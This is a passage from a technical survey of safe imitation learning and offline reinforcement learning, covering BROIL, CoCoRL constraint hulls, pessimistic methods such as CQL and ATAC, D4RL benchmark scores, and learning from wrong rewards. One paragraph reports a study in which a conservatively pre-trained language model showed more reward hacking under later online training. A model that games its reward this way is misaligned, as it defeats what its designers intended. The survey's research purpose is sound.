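With α = 0.75, the conditional value at risk is the average over the worst quarter, which here is one candidate. Under the absolute objective with λ = 0, the path scores −20 and the shortcut −17, so the robot drives through the flowers because gravel might carry a large penalty, even though the demonstrator chose gravel. Under baseline regret, the path scores 0 and the shortcut −9, so the robot stays on the path. The shortcut's average gain is 3, and the robot switches to it once λ exceeds 0.75. At λ = 1 the two objectives always agree, because the choice of zero point does not change which plan has the highest average return.

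Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, explain the difference with the feature-by-feature sum behind the feature-matching guarantee. If the policy visits a feature exactly as often as the demonstrator, that feature's term is zero, whatever weight a candidate reward gives it. A shortcut with four cells of gravel and two of flowers would be risky only because of the flowers. Visiting a feature less often than the demonstrator can also be risky, if the feature might be valuable. Where the posterior is confident, the robot can still depart from the demonstrator and do better. But the term is also zero when the policy matches the demonstrator's mistakes. If the demonstrator routinely runs over a garden hose, running over it equally often adds no measured risk.

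Both objectives reduce to a linear program, a kind of optimization problem for which fast solvers exist. The main unknowns are the policy's discounted occupancies of each state and action, not scaled to sum to one. These numbers have to balance, so that visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Returns are linear in them. The conditional value at risk is the largest value, over all cutoffs σ, of

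σ − (average shortfall below σ) / (1 − α)

For the shortcut's gains with α = 0.5, the best cutoff is 3. Only the gain of −9 falls below it, by 12, so the average shortfall is 3 and the formula gives 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, which is the average of the two worst gains. The problem needs one extra variable per sampled reward to record the shortfall, and it remains linear. Brown and colleagues solved a 60-by-60 grid in about two minutes on a laptop. Value at risk is the cutoff for the worst 1 − α of gains, rather than the average below that cutoff. Optimizing it is NP-hard and ignores how bad the gains below the cutoff are.

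### Evidence for hedging

Brown and colleagues first tried the absolute objective without a demonstrator, on a factory machine where neglect costs little on average but occasionally costs a great deal. The policy never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two states before that.

The other case study compares the two objectives. On a small grid, one demonstration crossed only white cells, leaving it unclear how bad the red cells were. With 2,000 sampled rewards, α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the baseline regret policy avoided red cells completely. The absolute policy crossed one red cell, because the white cells on the longer route probably carried penalties too. Two feature-matching methods produced highly random policies. BROIL scored better than both, but it was evaluated on the same posterior it had optimized for, and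 there was no true reward. The case study confirms that the two objectives behave as the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence that either avoids real hazards.

The linear program requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Javed and colleagues replaced it with gradient-based training in a version called PG-BROIL. At each update, PG-BROIL estimates the current policy's return under every sampled reward and gives more weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. They compared it on three tasks with five other ways of learning from demonstrations. In the first task, a simulated robot collected trash and had to stay out of a gray border. In the second, a robot arm reached for a target, sometimes with a region of unknown value in the way. The third was the Atari game *Boxing*.

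| Measure | PG-BROIL | Best rival on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trash collected | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Steps in the gray border | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Arm: steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Boxing: hits landed minus hits taken | 23.9 | 1.7 |

The arm results are the most relevant to unfamiliar hazards, because no demonstration entered the unknown region. The rival that spent 2.1 steps there spent only 4.6 steps at the target. The rival that spent 94.5 steps at the target optimized the average reward of the same posterior, and it spent 13.5 steps in the unknown region. Hedging therefore avoided most of the exposure while still accomplishing the task. However, there were only three training runs, and the standard deviations for steps at the target were above 60 for both methods. For the trash and boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report the best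 λ they tried, which makes the method look better. Training could also become unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation test, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.2 on both average return and tail risk.

These experiments used the absolute objective, so they support hedging in general more than they support using the demonstrator as a comparison point. In the arm task, the choice of objective probably matters little, because the demonstrator never visited the unknown region. Its count for that feature was therefore zero, and subtracting it has no effect. The two objectives differ when the demonstrator often visits something whose value is uncertain, as in the gravel example, and the evidence for that case comes from the small grid.

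Brown and colleagues state plainly that BROIL does not guarantee safety. Like inverse reward design, it protects only against rewards in the posterior.

### A region enclosed by safe demonstrations

A boundary can give a guarantee without a posterior. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers demonstrators who want different things but respect the same limits, such as drivers with different destinations. Each limit caps the expected total of a cost that is linear in known features. The learner isn't given the demonstrators' rewards, the costs or the limits. It is given a new reward and has to find a good policy for it that respects the limits.

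The CoCoRL method takes the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose the features are the shares of driving time spent speeding and tailgating, and three safe drivers are at (0.20, 0.04), (0.04, 0.20) and (0.04, 0.04). The hull is the triangle with these points as corners. It contains (0.12, 0.12), the average of the first two.

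The proof that every policy in the hull is safe takes one line. Let *c* be the weights of some cost, *L* its limit, *f*ᵢ the feature expectations of driver *i*, and *p*ᵢ nonnegative proportions that sum to one. Each driver is safe, so *c*·*f*ᵢ ≤ *L*, and therefore

*c*·(*p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + …) = *p*₁(*c*·*f*₁) + *p*₂(*c*·*f*₂) + … ≤ *L*

The argument works for any cost weights and any limit, so the learner doesn't need to know them. It also doesn't depend on the dynamics, so if the costs and limits stay the same in a new environment, a policy is still safe there if its totals fall inside the old hull. With a single demonstrator, the hull is one point and the method reduces to feature matching.

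No larger set comes with this guarantee unless the designer knows more. For example, a policy at (0.20, 0.20) could be unsafe even though the drivers reached 0.20 on each feature separately. The true constraint might be that the two shares sum to at most 0.24, which all three drivers satisfy but the new policy violates. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints is consistent with every demonstration and rules that policy out.

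A policy that never speeds or tailgates is also outside the hull. Without knowing each feature's direction, meaning whether more of it is better or worse, the learner can't exclude a rule that requires some speeding. A designer who knows that both features are always harmful could safely add every policy that has no more speeding and no more tailgating than some point in the hull. This would enlarge the safe region, but CoCoRL doesn't use such knowledge. Syed and Schapire's learner uses the directions of its features, which lets it improve on its demonstrator.

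Safety here means staying within set limits on average. In the driving experiments, the limits allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps and speeding in up to 20%. The hull therefore allows the same rate of harm as the demonstrators' limits.

Inferring a reward from the demonstrations would not give the same protection. For example, if an agent chooses between two actions and may take each at most half the time, the only safe policy picks them equally often. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both actions, so always picking the first action is also optimal, even though it is unsafe. CoCoRL avoids this by turning each face of the hull into a linear constraint and passing these constraints to a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning.

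### Grid and driving experiments

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Over 100 random seeds, it consistently produced safe policies, and with more demonstrations their return approached the highest that a safe policy could achieve. Three methods based on inferring rewards all violated constraints, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

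A much simpler method did exactly as well on the same grid, even with new goals. It stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for the new reward. This is expected because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. The hull helped when the dynamics changed. The demonstrators' grid replaced 20% of actions with random ones, while the test grid was deterministic. On the test grid, the stored policies produced different totals and broke the constraints, but CoCoRL found new policies whose totals stayed inside the hull. This was the easier direction of change, because a policy on a deterministic grid can reproduce the randomness by acting randomly a fifth of the time. On a grid with more randomness than the demonstrators' grid, there may be no policy whose totals fall inside the hull.

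The driving tests used a simulated four-way intersection and five random seeds. The demonstrations were synthetic, optimized for varied destinations and driving styles under shared limits on speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. Lindner and colleagues tested a new task by showing only left and right turns and then rewarding going straight. They tested a new environment by collecting demonstrations among defensive drivers and evaluating the learner among aggressive ones. CoCoRL was safe in every setting and achieved high returns with about 200 demonstrations. Methods that inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke the speed and distance limits. Perfect copies of the demonstrated policies achieved higher returns than CoCoRL on familiar tasks, but did much worse at going straight and were unsafe among aggressive drivers.

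Some of CoCoRL's safety came from a fallback. When the optimizer found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the intersection, which gave a return of zero. A designer had to know in advance that stopping was safe. Lindner and colleagues confirmed that every policy the optimizer did find inside the hull satisfied the true constraints.

### What the boundary takes for granted

The guarantee requires every demonstration to be safe. If a reckless driver adds a demonstration at (0.80, 0.04) to the three earlier ones, the hull expands to include (0.42, 0.04), and further safe demonstrations cannot shrink it. The practical version of CoCoRL makes this worse. To keep the hull simple, it repeatedly adds the demonstration farthest from the current hull, so an unsafe outlier is likely to enter early. Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations and suitable features among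 the main limitations.

If a relevant feature is missing, the hull can include unsafe policies. The three drivers may never have tailgated while speeding, yet a policy at (0.12, 0.12) could always do the two together. If the combination is what causes crashes, the learner needs a separate feature for it. Extra features can make the hull too restrictive. In the driving tests, Lindner and colleagues inferred constraints from only the four features that the true constraints used. If they had included the feature for reaching the goal straight ahead, the hull would have fixed it at zero, because every demonstration turned left or right, and the new task would have been ruled out. The successful transfer therefore depended on knowing which features could matter for safety. Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with all the features, given more numerous and more diverse demonstrations,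 which for this task would have to include driving straight.

The diversity of the demonstrations matters even with the right features, because similar demonstrations give a small hull. Lindner and colleagues prove that the loss from staying inside the hull shrinks to zero as demonstrations are added, if the demonstrators are optimal, or nearly so, for linear rewards drawn from the same distribution as the new tasks. For optimal demonstrators, their bound depends on the number of corners of the true safe region. A 90% chance of no loss needs at most about 460 demonstrations with 10 corners and about 6,900 with 100. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

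Better-chosen demonstrations can reduce the number needed. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes start and goal states close to the estimated edge of the unsafe region, so that a demonstrator taking the shortest safe route is likely to follow that edge. Knowing what the demonstrators wanted also helps. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume known cost functions. If an optimal demonstrator did not take a possible lower-cost trajectory, that trajectory must have been unsafe. This gives the learner examples of what to avoid, which safe demonstrations alone cannot provide. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume observable rewards, but their method accepts some potentially unsafe steps when the reward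 is high enough, because it scores actions by a mixture of expected reward and estimated safety.

Finally, the proof uses exact feature expectations, whereas real demonstrations give only estimates. Suppose there are 200 demonstrators, four features and four constraints, with per-step costs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so totals can reach 10. To be 95% confident of exceeding no limit by more than 0.1, Lindner and colleagues' formula requires about 19,000 trajectories from each demonstrator. Their proof seems to omit a square in a standard inequality, and correcting it raises the figure to about 48,000. Few human demonstrators would provide even a hundred. The errors also tend to make the hull too large, since its corners are the most extreme estimates. Lindner and colleagues describe a stricter hull that contains only points inside every hull compatible with the estimates.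 It restores the guarantee with high probability, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and it can be empty when the estimates are poor.

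## Offline reinforcement learning that distrusts what its data do not cover

CoCoRL's learner knew that its demonstrators were safe but did not know their rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner usually receives a fixed dataset that includes rewards, with no guarantee that the recorded behavior was good. Each record gives a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and the learner cannot try anything for itself. The records might come from a hospital or a fleet of cars. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines the behavior policy as the frequency of each action in each state of the dataset, so the definition applies even when many people or programs collected the data.

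Most offline methods keep the learner close to the data anyway, because value estimates are unreliable for actions that are rare or absent in the data. A learner that maximizes its estimates tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated.

### Why untried actions look good

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a single decision. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. Suppose the dataset has 99 records of A and one of B. There is a 25% chance that the one record of B shows a reward of 1. If it does, a learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average will choose B, and on every later decision it will get, on average, half the reward it could have had. With 20 actions like B, each recorded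 once, the chance that at least one shows a 1 is 99.7%.

A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data and this learner still loses nearly 0.3 on average. Jin, Yang and Wang call the cause a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). Each action's average has zero expected error, but the chosen action's average does not, because the learner chose that action partly because of its error.

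When decisions come in sequence, errors about untried actions can also spread to earlier decisions. Most algorithms estimate a Q-value for each state and action, which is the expected discounted return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. They fit it to the recorded reward plus γ times the estimated value of the policy's next action, which may not appear in the data for that state. Suppose a neural network gives an untried action a value of 50 when its true value is 5. With γ = 0.99, the recorded action leading to that state gets credit for 49.5, and the one before it for about 49. An agent that could collect new data would try the overrated action and correct the estimate. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this extrapolation error as the key problem of learning offline.

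### Subtracting a margin of error

The most direct remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues score each action by

average recorded reward − √(log(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

where *k* is the number of actions, *n* is the number of times this action appears in the data, and δ is the accepted chance that some average lies further from the truth than its penalty. Four times as many records halve the penalty. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.48/√*n*, which is 0.15 for A and 1.48 for B. A then scores 0.35 and B scores −0.48, so the learner picks A. Even if B paid 1 every time, the learner would need six records of it before switching.

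The guarantee follows from three inequalities:

true value of the chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2 × (best action's penalty)

The middle one holds because the learner picks the highest score, and the outer two hold whenever every average is within its penalty of the truth. So in the example, the loss is at most 0.30, with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on how poorly the data cover the other actions. The same argument works with any well-recorded action in place of the best one.

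Jin and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backward from the last step and subtracts a penalty from each Q-value before choosing actions. The resulting policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's path. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that earlier guarantees needed data covering every policy the learner might consider, whereas pessimism needs data covering only one good policy.

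Rashidinejad and colleagues measure that coverage by dividing how often the optimal policy visits each state-action pair by how often the pair appears in the data, and taking the largest ratio. In the single-decision case, the bound on the loss grows with the square root of this ratio and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If the best action makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 100.

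Their analysis also shows when imitation is better. As the penalty weight grows, the learner ends up choosing the most common action in the data, and as it shrinks, the action with the highest average reward. Choosing the most common action loses less than a millionth on average if the best action makes up three quarters of 100 records, but it fails completely when the best action is in the minority, and no single penalty weight is optimal in both situations. A designer who knows that the data come mostly from a competent agent can do better by copying that agent than by being pessimistic.

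The penalty can also be larger than necessary, because it depends only on the count even though A's reward never varies. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls count-only penalties overly pessimistic and recommends ones that account for variance.

### Penalizing distance from the behavior policy

Counting visits is impractical when states are camera images or joint angles, since no state occurs twice. Behavior regularization penalizes the policy for differing from the behavior policy instead. Wu and colleagues' framework, BRAC, maximizes the expected discounted sum of

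reward − α × *D*(policy, behavior policy)

where *D* is a divergence between the two action distributions in the current state, and α sets its weight. This version makes an action less attractive if it leads to later departures. A simpler version leaves the Q-values alone and subtracts the penalty only when updating the policy.

"Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares many variants of a penalty for straying from the policy that collected the data. The tests used four simulated robots, with a million records per dataset from half-trained policies with added noise. KL divergence and three alternative ways of measuring the difference between policies performed about equally well. Penalizing the values was slightly better than penalizing only the policy, but more sensitive to tuning. An ordinary algorithm without a penalty worked on only one of the four robots.

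TD3+BC, by Fujimoto and Gu, reduces the idea to one changed line of code in TD3, a standard algorithm. It picks the policy π that maximizes the average over the data of

λ*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)²

where *a* is the recorded action and λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the data always show 0.2, and the estimated value rises by 1 per unit of steering. Without the squared term, the learner would steer at 1. If the average Q-value is 10, then λ = 0.25 and it steers at 0.325. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes nothing, because λ shrinks to match.

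The squared distance works poorly when good behavior takes several forms. If half the recorded drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, driving straight into the tree gives the smallest average squared distance. More expressive models of the behavior policy address this. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, which can represent several separate clusters of actions, and reports better scores than the methods it compares against. According to *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a poor model of the behavior policy can make the penalty too strict or let the learned policy drift to actions the data do not support.

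More data shrinks the penalty from a lower confidence bound but not the penalty from behavior regularization. Suppose B makes up 1% of the records. Always choosing B has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the behavior policy, whether the dataset holds 100 records or a million. The count-based penalty falls from 1.48 to 0.015 over the same range. Behavior regularization therefore still discourages an unusual action even after the data leave little doubt that its reward is high.

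### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the value estimates themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit Q by minimizing

α × (average *Q* of the policy's actions − average *Q* of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error in fitting the data)

Minimizing this for a single state, without approximation error, gives

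*Q*(*a*) = usual estimate − α × (π(*a*)/π_b(*a*) − 1)

where π_b is the behavior policy. An action loses value if the policy takes it more often than the data do, and gains value if the policy takes it less often. Suppose B makes up 1% of the data and the policy picks it half the time. B's value falls by 49α and A's rises by about 0.5α. Averaged over the policy's choices, the reduction is 24.25α, which is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data.

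CQL is closely related to behavior regularization, even though it never penalizes the policy directly. It guarantees a lower bound on the policy's average value in each state, but it may still overestimate the values of individual actions that are common in the data. The bound holds only if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, though the required α shrinks as data accumulate. The practical version replaces the policy's average with a smoothed maximum over all actions, so it most strongly lowers the estimated value of whichever action currently looks best.

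Staying near the data in this sense means staying near a mixture of all the policies that collected them. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert records with random ones on two simulated robots, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) performed worse as the share of random records increased.

### Pessimism relative to the behavior policy

The methods so far estimate a policy's value cautiously but in absolute terms, so the policy they choose can still be worse than the behavior policy, as can happen with BROIL's absolute objective.

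ATAC, short for Adversarially Trained Actor Critic, measures pessimism from the behavior policy. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game like Syed and Schapire's, except that the opponent picks a value function *f* rather than reward weights. For any policy π the learner proposes, the opponent minimizes

average of [*f*(*s*, π(*s*)) − *f*(*s*, *a*)] + β × (squared error of *f* on the data)

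The average runs over recorded states and actions. The bracket compares the policy's action with the recorded one, and β controls how closely *f* must fit the recorded rewards and transitions. The learner picks the policy that maximizes the bracket's average under the opponent's *f*.

If *f* is the policy's true value function, the error term is zero and the bracket's average equals (1 − γ) times the policy's true gain over the behavior policy. Because the opponent chooses *f* to minimize the objective, the learner's estimate of the gain never exceeds the true gain. Copying the behavior policy makes the bracket average zero for every *f*, so the learner can always get an estimate of at least zero. The policy it picks is therefore at least as good as the behavior policy, for any β ≥ 0.

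The proof assumes that the opponent's candidates include the true value function of every policy the learner might propose, and that the learner's candidates include the behavior policy. With finite data, the learned policy may perform worse than the behavior policy, but the gap shrinks as records accumulate, provided that β grows more slowly than the number of records and the optimizer works well. To beat the behavior policy by much, the learner also needs a suitable β and data that cover a better policy.

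On a simulated hopping robot, Cheng and colleagues' method, ATAC, beat the behavior policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, whereas a version with absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. This tolerance matters because nobody can tune an offline method without running it. Wu and colleagues found that the learned Q-values were a poor guide to actual performance, so they chose their settings by testing policies in the simulator. With ATAC, a designer could start at β = 0, where the learner imitates the behavior policy, and raise β gradually while watching the results.

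### Benchmark scores from 2020 to 2022

Researchers usually tested these methods on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets from simulators, where a score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. Cheng and colleagues compiled the following scores, taking those for TD3+BC and CQL from the original papers. Cloning means training a network to copy the recorded actions.

| Dataset | Behavior policy | Cloning | TD3+BC | CQL | ATAC |
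|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, half-trained policy | 44.2 | 29.0 | 99.5 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Walking robot, records of its training | 14.8 | 11.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 92.5 |
| Running robot, random actions | −0.1 | 2.1 | 10.2 | 35.4 | 3.9 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 34.4 | – | 37.5 | 53.1 |
| Robot hand opening a door, human demonstrations | 28.6 | 0.5 | – | 9.9 | 2.5 |

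On the first two datasets, all three offline methods did better than the policies that collected the data, sometimes by a wide margin. On the human demonstrations, they did worse than the demonstrators. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL beat cloning on several human datasets, but on the pen task both scored less than a fifth as much as the demonstrators. ATAC did not match the demonstrators at any β. Cheng and colleagues suspect that none of the policies the learner could choose from behaved like the demonstrators, which would violate a condition of the guarantee. This is a serious limitation because human demonstrations are probably the most common source of a baseline that someone has reason to trust.

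The scores are also less reliable than they look. When Fujimoto and Gu reran CQL with its published code, it scored 44.2 on the first dataset, not the reported 86.6. In their own comparison over 15 datasets, TD3+BC totaled 979, against 764 for CQL and 595 for cloning. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours.

They also found that policies trained offline, including their own, sometimes did far worse in one episode than in the next, while a policy trained online was consistent. They attribute this to states that the data did not cover. Training evaluates Q-values only in recorded states, so it does not prepare the policy for the new states that its own actions lead to. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the policy stays near familiar outcomes.

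### When caution holds the learner back

Pessimistic offline methods pass up excellent options that the data barely cover. Even so, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding more pessimism improved several existing methods. But pessimism causes problems when the agent later trains online. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) notes that methods like CQL leave unfamiliar actions with artificially low values, which jump once online training begins.

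In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model offline on preference data at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version online against a learned reward. The more conservative the offline training, the more reward hacking later lowered the model's accuracy on school math problems. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and these come from a single model, so they are a reason to test the combination of conservative offline training and online training, but they don't establish a general rule.

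Behavior regularization can also fail because of how the clone represents its uncertainty. In continuous control, the clone usually models actions with a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the state. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a neural network learns the mean and variance from demonstrations, the variance tends to collapse toward zero in states far from those demonstrations, which makes the clone most confident where it has the least data.

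For normal distributions, the KL divergence contains the term

(difference in means)² / (2 × clone's variance)

Suppose the policy's mean differs from the clone's by 0.5. This term is 0.5 if the clone's standard deviation is 0.5, and 1,250 if it is 0.01. In the second case, the penalty overwhelms the reward and pulls the policy toward the clone's mean, which is little more than a guess. The penalty's gradient is inversely proportional to the clone's variance, so a small variance can also make training unstable.

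Rudner and colleagues fixed a clone's mean actions at a level that earned 60% of the best return and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank, the gradients exploded and returns stalled or collapsed. Neither setting a minimum variance nor combining several networks solved the problem. They instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance increases with distance from the data. On a door-opening task, with the same mean actions, policies trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time, while those trained with the networks' variances never exceeded a 20% success rate.

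In these experiments, the agent could explore a simulator and had a correct reward. The Gaussian process helps partly because it weakens the penalty far from the demonstrations, so the agent is free to learn there. With an unreliable reward, that freedom would be a drawback because the reward is least trustworthy in those states. A collapsed clone is no safer, because following its unreliable predictions in an unfamiliar state does not bring the agent back to a familiar one.

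### Doubt about the reward is a different doubt

Standard offline theory assumes that the recorded rewards are right. Jin and colleagues state this as a condition they call compliance, which requires the recorded rewards and transitions to come from the real decision problem. The uncertainty is about what would happen, and what it would be worth, where the data are thin. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that many pessimistic methods in effect plan for the worst within a set of possible environments, whereas inverse reward design does so within a set of possible rewards.

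The same penalty can cover both doubts when the outcomes missing from the data are also the ones the designer never considered, but the two sets only partly overlap. The parcel robot's designer gave flower beds a weight of 0. Suppose that 100 of the robot's 10,000 recorded trips cut through the flowers. Those trips have a recorded return of 0, while trips along the gravel path have a return of −4. Since returns now span 4 units, the confidence penalties are four times as large as before, 0.59 for the flowers and 0.06 for the path. The route through the flowers still scores much higher, and more records would widen its lead without revealing that the designer would have objected.

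Behavior regularization does better here because its penalty does not shrink with more data. With a KL penalty and α = 2, the best policy cuts through the flowers on about 7% of trips, however large the dataset. But the figure is this low because the behavior policy mostly avoided the flowers. If half the recorded trips had gone through them, it would be 88%.

ATAC's β controls the trade-off. At β = 0, the opponent ignores the recorded rewards, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the behavior policy holds for every true reward whose value functions are among the opponent's candidates. Raising β restricts the opponent to value functions that fit the recorded rewards. If those rewards are wrong, this can rule out the true value function, in which case the guarantee no longer covers what the designer wanted. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines how offline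 methods behave in practice when the rewards are wrong.

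## Offline learning from deliberately wrong rewards

If staying near the data protects against a wrong reward, an offline learner should still behave tolerably with its rewards erased or reversed. Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The learner did well on many standard datasets, sometimes better than with the true reward. It failed on others, and the difference depended mostly on how the data had been collected and truncated.

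### Three wrong rewards

Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained five offline algorithms. ATAC is pessimistic relative to the behavior policy, PSPI is pessimistic in absolute terms, and CQL lowers the values of unsupported actions. IQL has no explicit pessimism but evaluates only recorded actions. The decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts which action would lead to a requested return.

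Fifteen datasets came from D4RL and covered three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Another 15 came from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The study trained about 16,000 agents, including those from the tuning runs and a separate safety test.

The hopper's true reward pays it for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalizes both. ATAC's scores, on the scale where 100 corresponds to an expert, were:

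| Source of the hopper data | Behavior policy | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Half-trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Records of its training | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
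| Expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

Using the half-trained policy's data, ATAC kept the hopper upright for an average of at least 997 of 1,000 steps under each wrong reward. It averaged 808 steps with the true reward, and the recorded episodes averaged 457.

Averaging the published scores over all 15 D4RL datasets gives a less flattering picture. The behavior policies averaged 48.0 and cloning 52.6.

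| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 72.6 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 59.4 |
| PSPI | 73.5 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 59.0 |
| IQL | 67.6 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 42.1 |
| CQL | 69.2 | 31.7 | 30.6 | 40.4 |

The decision transformer's scores usually changed little with the reward, perhaps because it does not explicitly maximize return.

Learning from wrong rewards failed most clearly on the half-cheetah. ATAC averaged 43 to 44 on its five datasets with wrong rewards, below cloning's 48 and well below its own 57 with the true reward. On the mixture of half-trained and expert data, negating the reward cut ATAC's score from 91.5 to 41.0. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a slow run stays within the data just as long as a fast one.

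CQL's collapse seems to have a different cause. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the hopper or the walker falls. When they made the same deletion but kept the true reward, CQL's average score on those ten datasets dropped from 73 to 21, close to the 22 it scored with zero rewards. The deletion therefore explains most of the drop, possibly because it makes CQL's training unstable. ATAC's average stayed at about 80 when they made the deletion and kept the true reward.

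The deletion also affects what the good results mean, because the learner had no useful reward but learned from data from which someone had removed the failures. If the falls had stayed in, lying on the ground would have counted as a familiar state where the robot could remain, but removing them put falling outside the data.

Tuning also helped. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues chose settings separately for each dataset and each wrong reward by testing policies in the simulator and scoring them with the true reward. With negated rewards, this process selected the lowest available β for ATAC on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 4 for the true reward. With a low β, ATAC gives less weight to the recorded rewards. A designer who has only the wrong reward could not tune this way, so the scores are better evidence of what these algorithms can do than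 of what to expect in practice.

The average Meta-World results are a weak test of learning from wrong rewards, because even the true reward improved little on cloning. ATAC's success rate averaged 73% with the true reward, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones, while cloning reached 71%. Individual tasks were more informative. In the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 83% to 92% of the time with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. In the door-opening task, CQL's success rate fell from 82% with the true reward to 12% or less with any wrong one.

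### The key and the lava

A small grid world shows how a learner can succeed with a useless reward. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other actions. Once the agent is at the key, it receives no further reward. In 100 of the dataset's 500 episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out. In the other 400, it walks into the lava and the recording stops.

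A cloning agent takes the most common recorded action in each state, so it follows the 400 episodes into the lava and earns −1.19. Li and colleagues compared this agent with PEVI, an algorithm by Jin and colleagues that works backward from the last step. Their version of PEVI gives a very low value to any action missing from the data at that step. Suppose this value is −10 and the lava comes on the fourth step.

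There are no records of what happens after the lava, so every action there is worth −10. The step into the lava is then worth its recorded reward minus 10, and this low value carries back to the point where the routes divide. The records of the key route cover all 20 steps, so the −10 never enters its value. Ignoring PEVI's smaller penalty for low counts, the two routes score:

| Recorded reward | Lava route | Key route |
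|---|---|---|
| True | −11.03 | 0.92 |
| Zero | −10 | 0 |
| Random | −10 to −6 | 0 to 20 |
| Negated | −8.97 | −0.92 |

The key route wins in every row. In the experiment, PEVI earned 0.92, the best possible return, under all four rewards.

In Lavaland, the robot avoided lava because its training maps had none. Here, lava appears in 80% of the recorded episodes, and the agent avoids it because those episodes end at the lava. If they had continued for the full 20 steps, the data would have covered both routes, and the negated reward would have sent the agent into the lava.

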